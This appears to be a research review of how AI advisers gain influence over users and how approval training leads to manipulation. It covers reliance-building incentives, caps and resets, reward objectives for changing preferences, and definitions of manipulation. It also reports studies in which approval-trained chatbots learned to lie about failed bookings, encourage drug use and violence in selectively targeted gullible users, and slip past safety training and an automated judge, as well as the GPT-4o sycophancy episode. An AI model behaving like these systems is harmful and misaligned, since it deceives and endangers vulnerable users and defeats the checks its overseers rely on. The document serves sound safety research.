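In this formula, *x* is the person's situation, *u* is what they want and *V*<sub>u</sub> is how much of it they get over time. The person picks the best plan π that doesn't depend on the adviser's messages, and the adviser then picks the messages σ that are worst for that plan.

Suppose Ruth can spend each evening applying for day jobs, which is worth 1 to her, or watching television, which is worth 0. On her own, she would apply every evening. If her reliance on the assistant is 0.60 and it always recommends television, she applies on only 40% of evenings, so she can guarantee herself only 0.4 per evening. A count of her options would still be two, and she could truthfully say that nobody had forced her to do anything.

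If the assistant always told her to apply for jobs, she would apply every evening and lose nothing, but her guarantee would still be 0.4. Oberman bases this on Pettit's idea of freedom. A kind assistant with that much influence is like the guard who happens to be in a good mood. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure of power would give a different answer, because it uses a prediction of what the AI will actually do and so counts kindness in full.

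Oberman also calculates a second number, which compares what the person could have got alone at the start with what they can get now, and credits the adviser for any real help. For the kind assistant, this number shows no loss. A company that published only the second number would accurately describe how Ruth's evenings had gone, but readers wouldn't learn that she could no longer resist if the advice changed.

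Each possible set of wants has its own guarantee, so nobody has to decide what Ruth wants before calculating her power. Oberman proves that higher reliance never raises any of these guarantees and can lower them. The proof assumes the messages can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. That seems realistic for a chatbot, which can always tell someone to carry on as they were.

### When building reliance pays

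An adviser that earns approval has a reason to build reliance if people who already defer to it also rate it more highly. Oberman assumes they do, because they second-guess the same answer less. Approval in each round is *q* + αε, where *q* depends on the message's content and α is the extra approval that comes with full reliance. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer and immediately loses an amount *c* of approval.

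In the main example, α = 1, *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01 and reliance never fades. The first such message loses 0.1 now and adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the adviser's patience, γ, which is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. The later gains add up to 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.90 they come to 0.09, which is too little to cover the loss. With γ = 0.95 they come to 0.19, which is nearly twice the loss. In general, building reliance can pay only if γ is above

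γ* = *c*/(αη + *c*(1 − δ)),

which is about 0.909 here.

The best policy for a patient adviser is to build reliance early and then stop. An inspector who arrived after it stopped would find only plain, helpful answers. With γ = 0.95, the adviser would send 64 reliance-building messages in a row, raising reliance to about 47%, and then give only plain answers. With γ = 0.99, it would keep building reliance until it reached about 90%.

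Short sessions can remove the incentive to build reliance because they leave less time to recover the loss. Suppose that γ is 0.95 and that reliance returns to zero at the end of every session. In a session of fifteen rounds, a message that builds reliance in the first round produces gains of 0.097 over the fourteen later rounds. That is just below the loss of 0.1, so the best policy never builds reliance. In a session of sixteen rounds, the gains rise to 0.102, so the best policy does build reliance.

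The adviser first has an incentive to build reliance at sixteen rounds, but the difference is very small. It would send only one message that builds reliance, and reliance would rise to 1%, which does not put the user in danger. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If each message built reliance ten times as fast (η = 0.1), the adviser would have an incentive to build reliance in sessions of only three rounds.

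If the model is right, developers could give an assistant an incentive to build reliance without changing what they reward. An assistant that behaved well in short test sessions could develop this incentive once the company gave it a long memory and trained it on approval over months. This complicates the proposal by Anderson and colleagues to reward assistants for how users are doing weeks later. A longer horizon helps if the later reward measures something that reliance can't raise. If Ruth gives higher satisfaction scores only because she relies on the assistant, the longer horizon strengthens the assistant's incentive to encourage that reliance.

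### What caps and resets can do

Before releasing an oracle, a developer might check that people rarely follow its advice and that no message can shift their behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Oberman shows that the oracle will always pass the second test, because a message affects behaviour only through reliance. The message's effect stays within the limit set by reliance even as that limit rises from nearly zero to nearly one. The first test can be accurate on the day of release without showing how often people will follow the advice over the following year.

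A *cap* keeps reliance below a fixed level, however the conversation goes. In the job-application example, if Ruth's reliance could never exceed 0.05, she could guarantee herself at least 0.95 per evening. Oberman also proves that, in general, a cap of ε̄ lowers a person's guarantee by at most ε̄/(1 − γ)², where γ discounts the person's future. With ε̄ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5 out of a possible 10. The limit is so loose because a single piece of advice can have lasting effects.

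A cap doesn't undo those effects. Suppose Ruth belongs to a good pension scheme that she can't rejoin if she leaves, and the assistant advises her every week to leave it. If she has a 5% chance of following the advice each week, the chance that she is still in the scheme after a year is 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or about 7%. She will probably leave even though her reliance on the assistant never exceeds the cap. An adviser also still has an incentive to build reliance up to the permitted level.

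A *reset* wipes the memory of the relationship after a set number of rounds. If the sessions are short enough, as with the fifteen rounds above, a reset removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance. But if the adviser built reliance for some other reason, a reset wouldn't limit how much influence it could gain within a session. With η = 0.1, reliance could reach 0.77 by the fifteenth round. A reset also wouldn't get Ruth back into her pension scheme.

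Each safeguard would be hard to put into practice. To enforce a cap, a company would need to know how much of Ruth's behaviour is due to the advice, which means estimating what she would have done without it. To reset the relationship, the company can delete what the assistant remembers about Ruth, but this doesn't remove her habit of following its recommendations. Oberman allows for a trusting user whose reliance is still well above zero after a reset. The adviser then has less to gain from increasing that reliance, but it already has much of the influence that the reset was meant to remove.

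Both safeguards also have drawbacks for users. A cap limits good advice as much as bad, and an assistant that forgets everything after fifteen rounds can't help someone through a year of debt repayments.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman's model holds the person's wants fixed. If the assistant persuaded Ruth that she preferred television to a day job, the model could not represent the change, so it does not cover Berlin's tyrant who conditions his subjects. Mitelut and colleagues simulated such changes with AI systems that were truthful and never coerced anyone. They report that these systems could drastically change people's goals and values even when the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They suggest a fixed limit on how far an AI may influence values. This resembles Oberman's cap but would presumably be even harder to enforce, because changes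 in values are harder to observe than changes in behavior.

The model also leaves out the most valuable way to use advice, which is to reason from it. A driver unexpectedly told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Ruth might hear that her bank will agree to a repayment plan, realise that her other creditors might do the same, and write to them herself. In Oberman's model, she either obeys a message or acts as if she had never read it. A person who can also reason from the messages can guarantee at least as much as the model predicts, so the model may exaggerate the loss for thoughtful users. Oberman hasn't established whether the amount they can guarantee also falls steadily as reliance grows.

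Reliance in the model depends on how strongly the messages encourage it, not on whether the advice is good. Oberman designed it this way to get guarantees that hold in the worst case. But this means a high ε doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Someone may be right to follow a good doctor's advice 90% of the time, even though this gives the doctor a great deal of power.

The model may be too optimistic in another respect, because it compares the person with what they could do alone on the first day and assumes that they keep that ability. The driver who has followed directions for a year can no longer navigate as well alone. A reset would end the reliance but leave the driver lost, and a cap would only slow the decline.

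Oberman doesn't fit any of the numbers to data, although he cites research that found users deferring to assistants in real conversations. The most important number to estimate is probably α, the extra approval that comes with reliance. If it is zero, the adviser gains nothing by building reliance, however patient it is. A company could begin to estimate α by showing the same answers to people who rely on the assistant to different degrees and comparing their ratings. To be sure that reliance raises the ratings, the company would have to vary reliance experimentally, because people may also come to rely on an assistant whose answers they already liked.

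## Where does honest influence end and manipulation begin?

An adviser can also change what a person wants, but that alone doesn't prove manipulation, because good teaching does the same. A child may start piano lessons only because her parents insist, and a few years later play for pleasure. Ruth's assistant might interest her in a career she had never considered, or it might talk her out of wanting a day job at all. If the company penalised every change in what Ruth wants, its assistant could teach her very little, but without any penalty the assistant could raise her score by giving her wants that are easier to satisfy.

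### Four criteria and what they miss

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they depend on different combinations of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each of these criteria gets some cases wrong.

An AI system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so increases its reward during training. Ruth's assistant has an incentive both to lower her aspirations and to encourage her to apply for jobs, so an incentive to influence her doesn't show that the influence is bad. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that an untrained system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by chance. A more likely case is a language model that picks up manipulative habits from the human writing it learns to imitate, which a company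 would miss if it examined only the reward.

A system *intends* a behaviour, as they use the word, if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require a mind. One proposed test is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. If Ruth's assistant complimented her purely out of trained habit, and would carry on even after the compliments stopped working, it would fail this test, but the compliments would still influence her answers. Some philosophers would call it manipulation if a person did this, because they require only that the person has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring an AI's intent from its designers' intent or the product's purpose, or else asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases.

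*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. People can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) centres its definition on covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. But a test for covertness could miss manipulation done openly. Suppose the company tells Ruth that it trains the assistant to keep her talking, and every night the assistant says it will be lonely if she logs off. She knows what it is doing and stays anyway. A strict test would also find covert influence in a music service that only recommended songs people were glad to hear, because hardly anyone understands how such services choose songs. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good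 proxy for manipulation but warn that relying on it can backfire.

*Harm* is the main reason people want a definition of manipulation, but some influence that looks manipulative does good. When a form registers people as organ donors unless they object, many more people are registered, mostly because changing a default takes effort. A test for harm might not count this as manipulation, even though it works through inertia rather than reasons. A definition can also wrongly classify influence as harmful. Carroll and colleagues discuss one based on bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and later repercussions, and its proposers concede that it might apply to a story that plays on the emotions.

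On a more formal account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To apply this to Ruth, the company would need to know what would have happened otherwise, and whether to judge that by her old wants or her new ones.

### When an AI can change its judge

The standard mathematical model of AI decisions has a single reward function that never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each of a person's *cognitive states*, θ, its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs or moods. The AI's action *a* can change both the state of the world *s* and θ, so the AI can change the standard by which it is judged.

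Suppose Ruth values an evening of exercise at 6 and an evening of scrolling through videos at 2. The assistant could persuade her to prefer scrolling, and she would then value exercise at 1 and scrolling at 9. If the company judges each evening by what Ruth wants at the time, persuading her counts as an improvement, because she goes from an evening of exercise worth 6 to an evening of scrolling worth 9. It counts as a loss if the company uses her original values, because scrolling was worth only 2 to her then.

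In most of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, the AI maximises a sum of rewards over time,

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>),

and someone has to choose which θ to use at each time *t*. The table applies all eight objectives to ten of Ruth's evenings. If the assistant leaves her alone, she exercises every evening and her wants stay the same. If it persuades her, she scrolls every evening, and her wants change after the first.

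| Objective | Wants that judge each evening | Persuade her | Leave her alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time Reward | Those she has that evening | **83** | 60 |
| Final Reward | Those she has at the end | **90** | 60 |
| Initial Reward | Those she had at the start | 20 | **60** |
| Natural Shifts Reward | Those she would have had without the AI | 20 | **60** |
| Constrained RT Reward | Those she has that evening, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Not allowed | **60** |
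| Myopic Reward | Those she has that evening, with no regard for later ones | 2 | **6** |
| Privileged Reward | One set that the designer considers correct | 20 (old wants) or **90** (new wants) | **60** (old wants) or 10 (new wants) |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Rejected, because her old wants rate it below inaction | **Allowed** |

(UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". ParetoUD allows a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, and no other such policy is better for one version without being worse for another.)

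Real-time Reward resembles the objective of a recommender system trained to maximise clicks over a long period. Carroll and colleagues compare Final Reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge a response after it has affected them. With Final Reward, persuading Ruth increases the reward even over a single evening, because she rates the evening after she has been persuaded.

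With Real-time Reward, whether the AI has an incentive to persuade Ruth depends on how far ahead it looks. The first evening of persuasion is worth only 2 to her, so over two evenings persuasion earns 11 and leaving her alone earns 12. Over three evenings, persuasion earns 20 and leaving her alone earns 18. A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Misleading headlines get clicks immediately and lose the reader's trust only later, so an AI that looks one step ahead will choose them. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

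Six of the eight objectives can stop the assistant from persuading Ruth to scroll, but they also stop it from teaching her to love music. Suppose an evening of music is worth 2 to her now and would be worth 9 after a few lessons, while exercise would fall to 1. The numbers in the table stay the same. Initial Reward rules out the lessons, 20 against 60, just as it ruled out the scrolling. Real-time Reward and Final Reward allow the lessons, but they also allowed the scrolling. With Privileged Reward, a designer could get both cases right by choosing Ruth's old wants for scrolling and her new ones for music, but the designer would first have to decide, without help from the formula, which change was good for her.

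Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a pair of examples. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if his feed showed him some, he would become a believer and want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, but once she was exercising, she would be glad of the nudges. In both cases, the person at first rates the AI's influence at −100 and being left alone at 10, and afterwards rates them at 100 and −100. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule that used only those numbers could do both. A fuller model could include whatever makes the cases different, but somebody would have to get that information from people for every kind of influence an assistant might have.

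A defender of Real-time Reward could also accept the result. If the numbers are right, the persuaded Bob gains more than the original Bob loses, so perhaps the feed should persuade him. This assumes that a 9 from one version of a person means as much as a 9 from another, which philosophers and economists dispute. The new Ruth, for example, may give higher scores without being better off.

Relying on a person's original wants has further problems. If Bob had started as a believer, an AI with Initial Reward would keep him one and bring him back if he drifted away. Such an AI can even change someone's wants. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, though he would rate every day of it at −10.

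Carroll and colleagues worked out what an AI would do under each objective in five examples and labelled the results by their own judgement. Only Constrained RT Reward and ParetoUD always avoided behaviour they considered undesirable, and both did so mostly by having the AI do nothing, which would leave Diana on the couch. They conclude that designers must either accept an AI too cautious to be much use or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

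### Compared with what?

Natural Shifts Reward compares Ruth's wants with those she would have had without the AI. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) objects to this baseline and to two others that researchers have considered. (A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off.) Byrnes works on the safety of future AI designed to resemble the human brain, and he wants such an AI to give people honest advice without manipulating them.

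In 2024 Max Harms, who also works on AI safety, proposed penalising an AI for any difference between people's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. He called this a stopgap and admitted that it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the stopgap is worse than Harms admits, because even plain, true information can change what a person wants.

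Harms replied in the comments that he meant only *terminal* values, what a person wants for its own sake. The AI could tell you that a shop is closed, which changes your plan to go there but not what you care about. It should not change how much you care about pigs by telling you harrowing stories about their suffering, unless something else was already pushing your values away from the baseline. He added that an AI could warp his values by telling him a series of facts. Byrnes then noted in the post that he might have overstated his objection, but he still doesn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

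Under Harms's distinction, the assistant could tell Ruth that her bank accepts repayment plans. The music lessons would still be forbidden, because a person who loves music wants it for its own sake.

**What the person would want after ideal reflection.** On this view, an AI gives counsel if it moves people towards what they would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and it manipulates them if it moves them away. The music lessons would be allowed if Ruth would have come to love music on reflection. Byrnes thinks this approach is worth exploring, but he has no idea what reward or training could produce an AI with that aim. He also doubts that ideal reflection has a definite result. Given unlimited time, a person might go mad or settle on false beliefs. An AI that served the wishes it imagined Ruth would reach might also disregard her actual instructions.

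One proposal is an AI that doesn't care what the person comes to want and provides relevant information without aiming at any particular change. Byrnes says this fits people's intuitions about manipulation well, but he rejects it because he doesn't think an AI could explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. It would have to notice where people were confused and look for better explanations. That means aiming to change their beliefs, which affect their desires.

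One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence without aiming for them to reach a particular conclusion. This seems like an improvement, since a teacher can check that a pupil has followed an argument without requiring agreement. It works less well for music, where the lesson succeeds only if the pupil's tastes change. Another commenter doubted that an AI eager to correct people could tell by introspection whether it was a good teacher or a sincere conspiracy theorist.

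### Is there an exact definition to find?

Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no precise definition, or at least none useful for making AI safe. He argues that people ordinarily treat a person's will as the start of a chain of causes. If someone lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people attribute the act to the liar's will, not yours. But wants have causes too, including hunger, upbringing and other people. The better an AI can predict what a person will come to want, the less reason it has to treat that person's will as a starting point, so it may lose the distinction between honest influence and manipulation that was supposed to restrain it.

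He also argues that people tend to describe influence they approve of as counsel or inspiration, and influence they dislike as manipulation. An AI with some other goal could therefore gradually change people's values while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

Several commenters thought he had given up too soon. One described deception without mentioning free will: an AI tells someone falsehoods or half-truths that predictably mislead them, and they then act in a way that serves the AI's preferences. This covers lies, but not an assistant that makes Ruth enjoy scrolling without giving her any false beliefs. Another pointed to clear cases, such as people who consent to therapy or coaching because they want to change. A third replied that a fair number of those people later feel manipulated by their therapist or coach.

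Jacob Cannell also replied, because Byrnes had accused him of dismissing the problem in his proposal to maximise human empowerment. Cannell said the passage Byrnes quoted was about technical details of the definition, but he agreed that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way for an AI to maximise their long-term potential. He thinks every approach to making AI safe will face this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

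Byrnes offers a guess, and it matters most for an AI that is far better at predicting people than they are at noticing its influence. People manage with many concepts that have no exact definition, and a company doesn't need to define manipulation to forbid its assistant from lying to Ruth or threatening her. The problem is harder when developers put a definition into the reward, because it becomes another proxy measure and training favours whatever influence falls just outside the definition.

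### Penalising changes in what people want

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested one such measure in simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they proposed that designers predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it, then penalise changes that differ too much from ones the designers trust. The method has four steps.

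1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender.
2. Choose some "safe shifts", meaning ways for preferences to develop that the designers don't expect to be a problem.
3. For each item a user would choose, calculate how much they would value it under the preferences the recommender gives them, and subtract how much they would value it under the safe ones.
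4. Train the recommender to earn engagement while keeping this gap small.

If the safe baseline is what Ruth wanted at the start, the gap for an evening of scrolling is 9 − 2 = 7. Subtracting it from her enjoyment leaves 9 − 7 = 2. An evening of exercise has no gap and keeps its full value of 6, so persuading her to scroll no longer gives the higher value. The designers must also decide how much weight to give the penalty. If they multiplied the gap by anything less than 3/7, or about 0.43, persuasion would still give the higher value.

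Carroll and colleagues call a baseline of initial preferences "very crude", because people's preferences change anyway. They instead use the preferences people would develop naturally, which they approximate with a recommender that shows items at random. But this baseline can reverse the result and penalize an assistant for helping someone stay as she was. Suppose Ruth would have drifted into scrolling on her own, so that her natural wants are 1 for exercise and 9 for scrolling. Scrolling then scores 9, because there is no gap between how much she values it and how much her natural self would. If the assistant instead helped her keep up her exercise, she would value it at 6 where her natural self would value it at 1, so the gap would be 5 and the score 6 − 5 = 1.

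In the simulation, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. With the random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way. On the researchers' metric, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The model trained on users' records predicted their preferences almost as well as one given the true rules.

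The ranking of the two recommenders without a penalty is more informative, because neither was trained on the metric. The third was trained to do well on it, so its better score shows that the training worked, but not that its users were better off. The users were also simulated, using rules from earlier work. With real people, nobody could check the predictions against the true rules, and designers would need another way to find out what users would have wanted without the system. A feed of random items can plausibly stand in for having no recommender, but the company would learn very little about Ruth's life without an assistant by giving her random replies.

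## Do AI systems trained on approval learn to manipulate?

*Approval training* means training a model to produce responses that users or raters score highly. In simulations, chatbots trained this way have learned to lie to users and encourage their harmful impulses. The evidence from human judges and from one update to ChatGPT concerns milder behaviour.

### Polarising simulated readers

In a recommender system, approval takes the form of clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term *user tampering* for a recommender changing a user's opinions because the new opinions will bring more engagement later. The paper's exact definition compares the actual recommender with the same recommender trained in a hypothetical world where recommendations have no effect on what people like. If the two would make different recommendations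 in some situation, the actual recommender is exploiting user tampering.

The simulated recommender shows a reader 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. The most left-wing of the five readers starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Under a rule loosely based on research into social media, articles from the opposing side make readers more partisan, which can raise their chance of clicking articles from their own side to as much as 75%.

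Under such a rule, a system can get more clicks by annoying people. Thirty left-wing articles, at a 40% click rate, would bring about 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to raise this reader's click rate on left-wing articles to 75%, those ten would bring about one click and the next twenty, all left-wing, would bring 15, for a total of about 16.

The recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying which side a partisan reader was on. It then showed left-wing readers mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter before switching to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and it used the same strategy on partisan readers who had not appeared in training. The rule gave it no influence over centrists, and it mostly recommended articles that matched their existing tastes.

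Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, so the simulation isn't evidence that real readers would react this way. But it shows that a standard learning algorithm can discover and use such a rule without anyone describing it. The algorithm settled on polarising readers each time the researchers retrained it, even though a simple recommender earned a similar reward by choosing at random for the first ten articles and then sticking to the source with the best click rate.

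This recommender changes the reader, who is part of the world it acts on, and doesn't tamper with the click counter. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for systems that alter their own reward function therefore don't apply to it.

### Wrong answers that people believe

A system can also win approval without changing what anyone wants, if people can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with 45 judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of approval training. Some judges had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Others had ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. The researchers knew the right answers and paid the judges more for finding them.

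They trained two small models, each with seven billion parameters, on rewards that stood in for human approval. For the questions, the rewards came from either a model of people's judgements on the same task or one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that judges relied on simple tests.

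| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgements on the same question task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed.

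After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas before training it had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so judges had to rely on a few tests of their own, which its faulty programs often passed. One program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

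The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval is the likely cause of the misleading answers.

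Judges with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But if Ruth asks her assistant whether a new loan would reduce her debts, she may be less able to catch an error than these judges, who knew that the answer might be wrong and had a financial incentive to find out.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Unlike the models in that experiment, which had no information about the people judging them, a deployed assistant may store a great deal about each user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what a chatbot might learn to do with such information.

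They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot of eight billion parameters that had already been through safety training, and repeated a cycle of four steps.

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users for one or two turns. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
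4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

The researchers used four settings, and at first every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could earn a good rating.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned to do | Average rating before training | Average rating after training |
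|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking tickets and tables | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Lie about the booking or talk the user out of it | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse extreme views | 6.8 | 9.6 |

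In one conversation, a chef asked about taking a little heroin before a food critic's visit, although he had promised his wife after an overdose that he would stay off it. The trained chatbot told him it was a great idea. In another, it reassured a transplant patient who was thinking of skipping the medicine that prevents organ rejection.

The original chatbot did almost none of this, apart from giving some bad advice on risky choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and spread between settings. A chatbot trained only to give advice on risky choices also lied about bookings, where its average rating was 7.7. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small compared with the models behind the leading chatbots.

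The researchers had set up the experiment to reward bad behaviour. The booking system failed every time, and the users who took a risk consistently enjoyed it. This part of the experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a harmful reply would earn the best rating in real conversations. It shows that where such a reply exists, simple training can lead a chatbot to give it, even if earlier safety training discouraged it.

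The simulated users' standards also stayed the same throughout, so Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. Unlike the recommender, which changed its readers' tastes, their chatbot exploited the ratings users were already inclined to give.

### Singling out 2% of users

Few people would approve of a therapist who recommended heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style experiment with a mixed population, in which most users gave high ratings to sound advice and only some were gameable. Each user had a stored profile, like the memory some commercial chatbots keep. A gameable user's profile suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other profiles described people who made their own decisions.

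Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the rest properly. In one example, it received the same message from two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who wanted to stop losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and suggested looking for its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak, and that he should yell at them more often.

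A company monitoring its ratings would have seen them improve. The gameable users' average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5, and everyone else's rose from 6.79 to 7.14. In a population with 2% gameable users, the overall average would rise from about 6.74 to 7.13, and the gameable users would account for only 0.04 of that increase. Following up small groups of users separately might reveal more. Training also rewarded the chatbot for being selective. A version trained only on gameable users averaged 1.4 with the others, so encouraging everyone would have sharply reduced its reward.

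The chatbot could learn to pick out gameable users without the word "gullible" as a clue. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable and the researchers varied the clue. In one, the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users. In the hardest versions, the opening messages contained little or no clue, so the chatbot had to identify gameable users from their next reply. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Weaker clues made it less selective, so it also harmed people who would have preferred good advice.

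Williams and colleagues also let a chatbot write private notes before it replied. In notes about Pedro, a gameable user tempted by methamphetamine, it planned not to mention the harm the drug would do him and reasoned that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. This looks like intent as Carroll, Chan and colleagues define it, since people can read the notes as planning towards an objective. More often, though, the chatbot seemed to use its notes to justify whatever training had rewarded. In the same notes on Pedro, for example, it wrote that a therapist has a duty to help him feel worthy.

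### How the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training. This made little difference in therapy-style conversations, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's results on public tests. Its score on one test of *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, fell from 0.14 before any of this training to 0.06, and its probability of producing toxic text fell from 12% to 4%. A developer who relied on those tests would have judged the harmful chatbot safer than the original.

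A likely explanation is that the two kinds of training interfered little with each other. The safety examples taught the chatbot how to answer the sort of prompts they contained, and the ratings taught it how to answer troubled users who wanted permission, and a model can learn both. Even without safety examples, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on these tests, because the tests didn't include the clues that set off its harmful behaviour.

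The other safeguard was an automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations and removed those it flagged as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was clearly the best. When the chatbot handled bookings, the judge stopped it from learning to lie, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. For example, one user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The booking system returned an error, which the chatbot didn't mention. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

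For example, suppose that a lie about a booking earns a rating of 9, talking the user out of booking earns a 6 and admitting the error earns a 3. Without a judge, training reinforces the lie. If a judge removes every lie, training reinforces talking the user out of booking, because that is still rated higher than admitting the error. The judge would have to catch the discouragement as well, which is harder because discouraging someone is sometimes good advice. GPT-4o-mini missed much of it, even though it had access to the booking errors and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

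The judge recognised most of the harmful therapy-style conversations, and the ones it let through were much milder. The chatbot still learned from these borderline cases to support harmful habits. For example, it told a truck driver that smoking was a necessary tool for his job.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

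OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and making changes related to memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

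OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial wasn't a held-out measure and could hardly have exposed the problem, because it measured whether users liked the model, which is close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve.

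Unlike the simulations, this case involved real users and a large model. However, OpenAI's explanation is tentative, and the release combined several changes, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable people. The flattery was obvious enough that users complained within days, which they might not have done if only 2% of them had received it.

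In its later statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI says it has changed how it uses feedback and is working on measuring long-term usefulness, not only whether a user liked an answer at the time. The statement describes aims and doesn't specify which signals now enter the reward.

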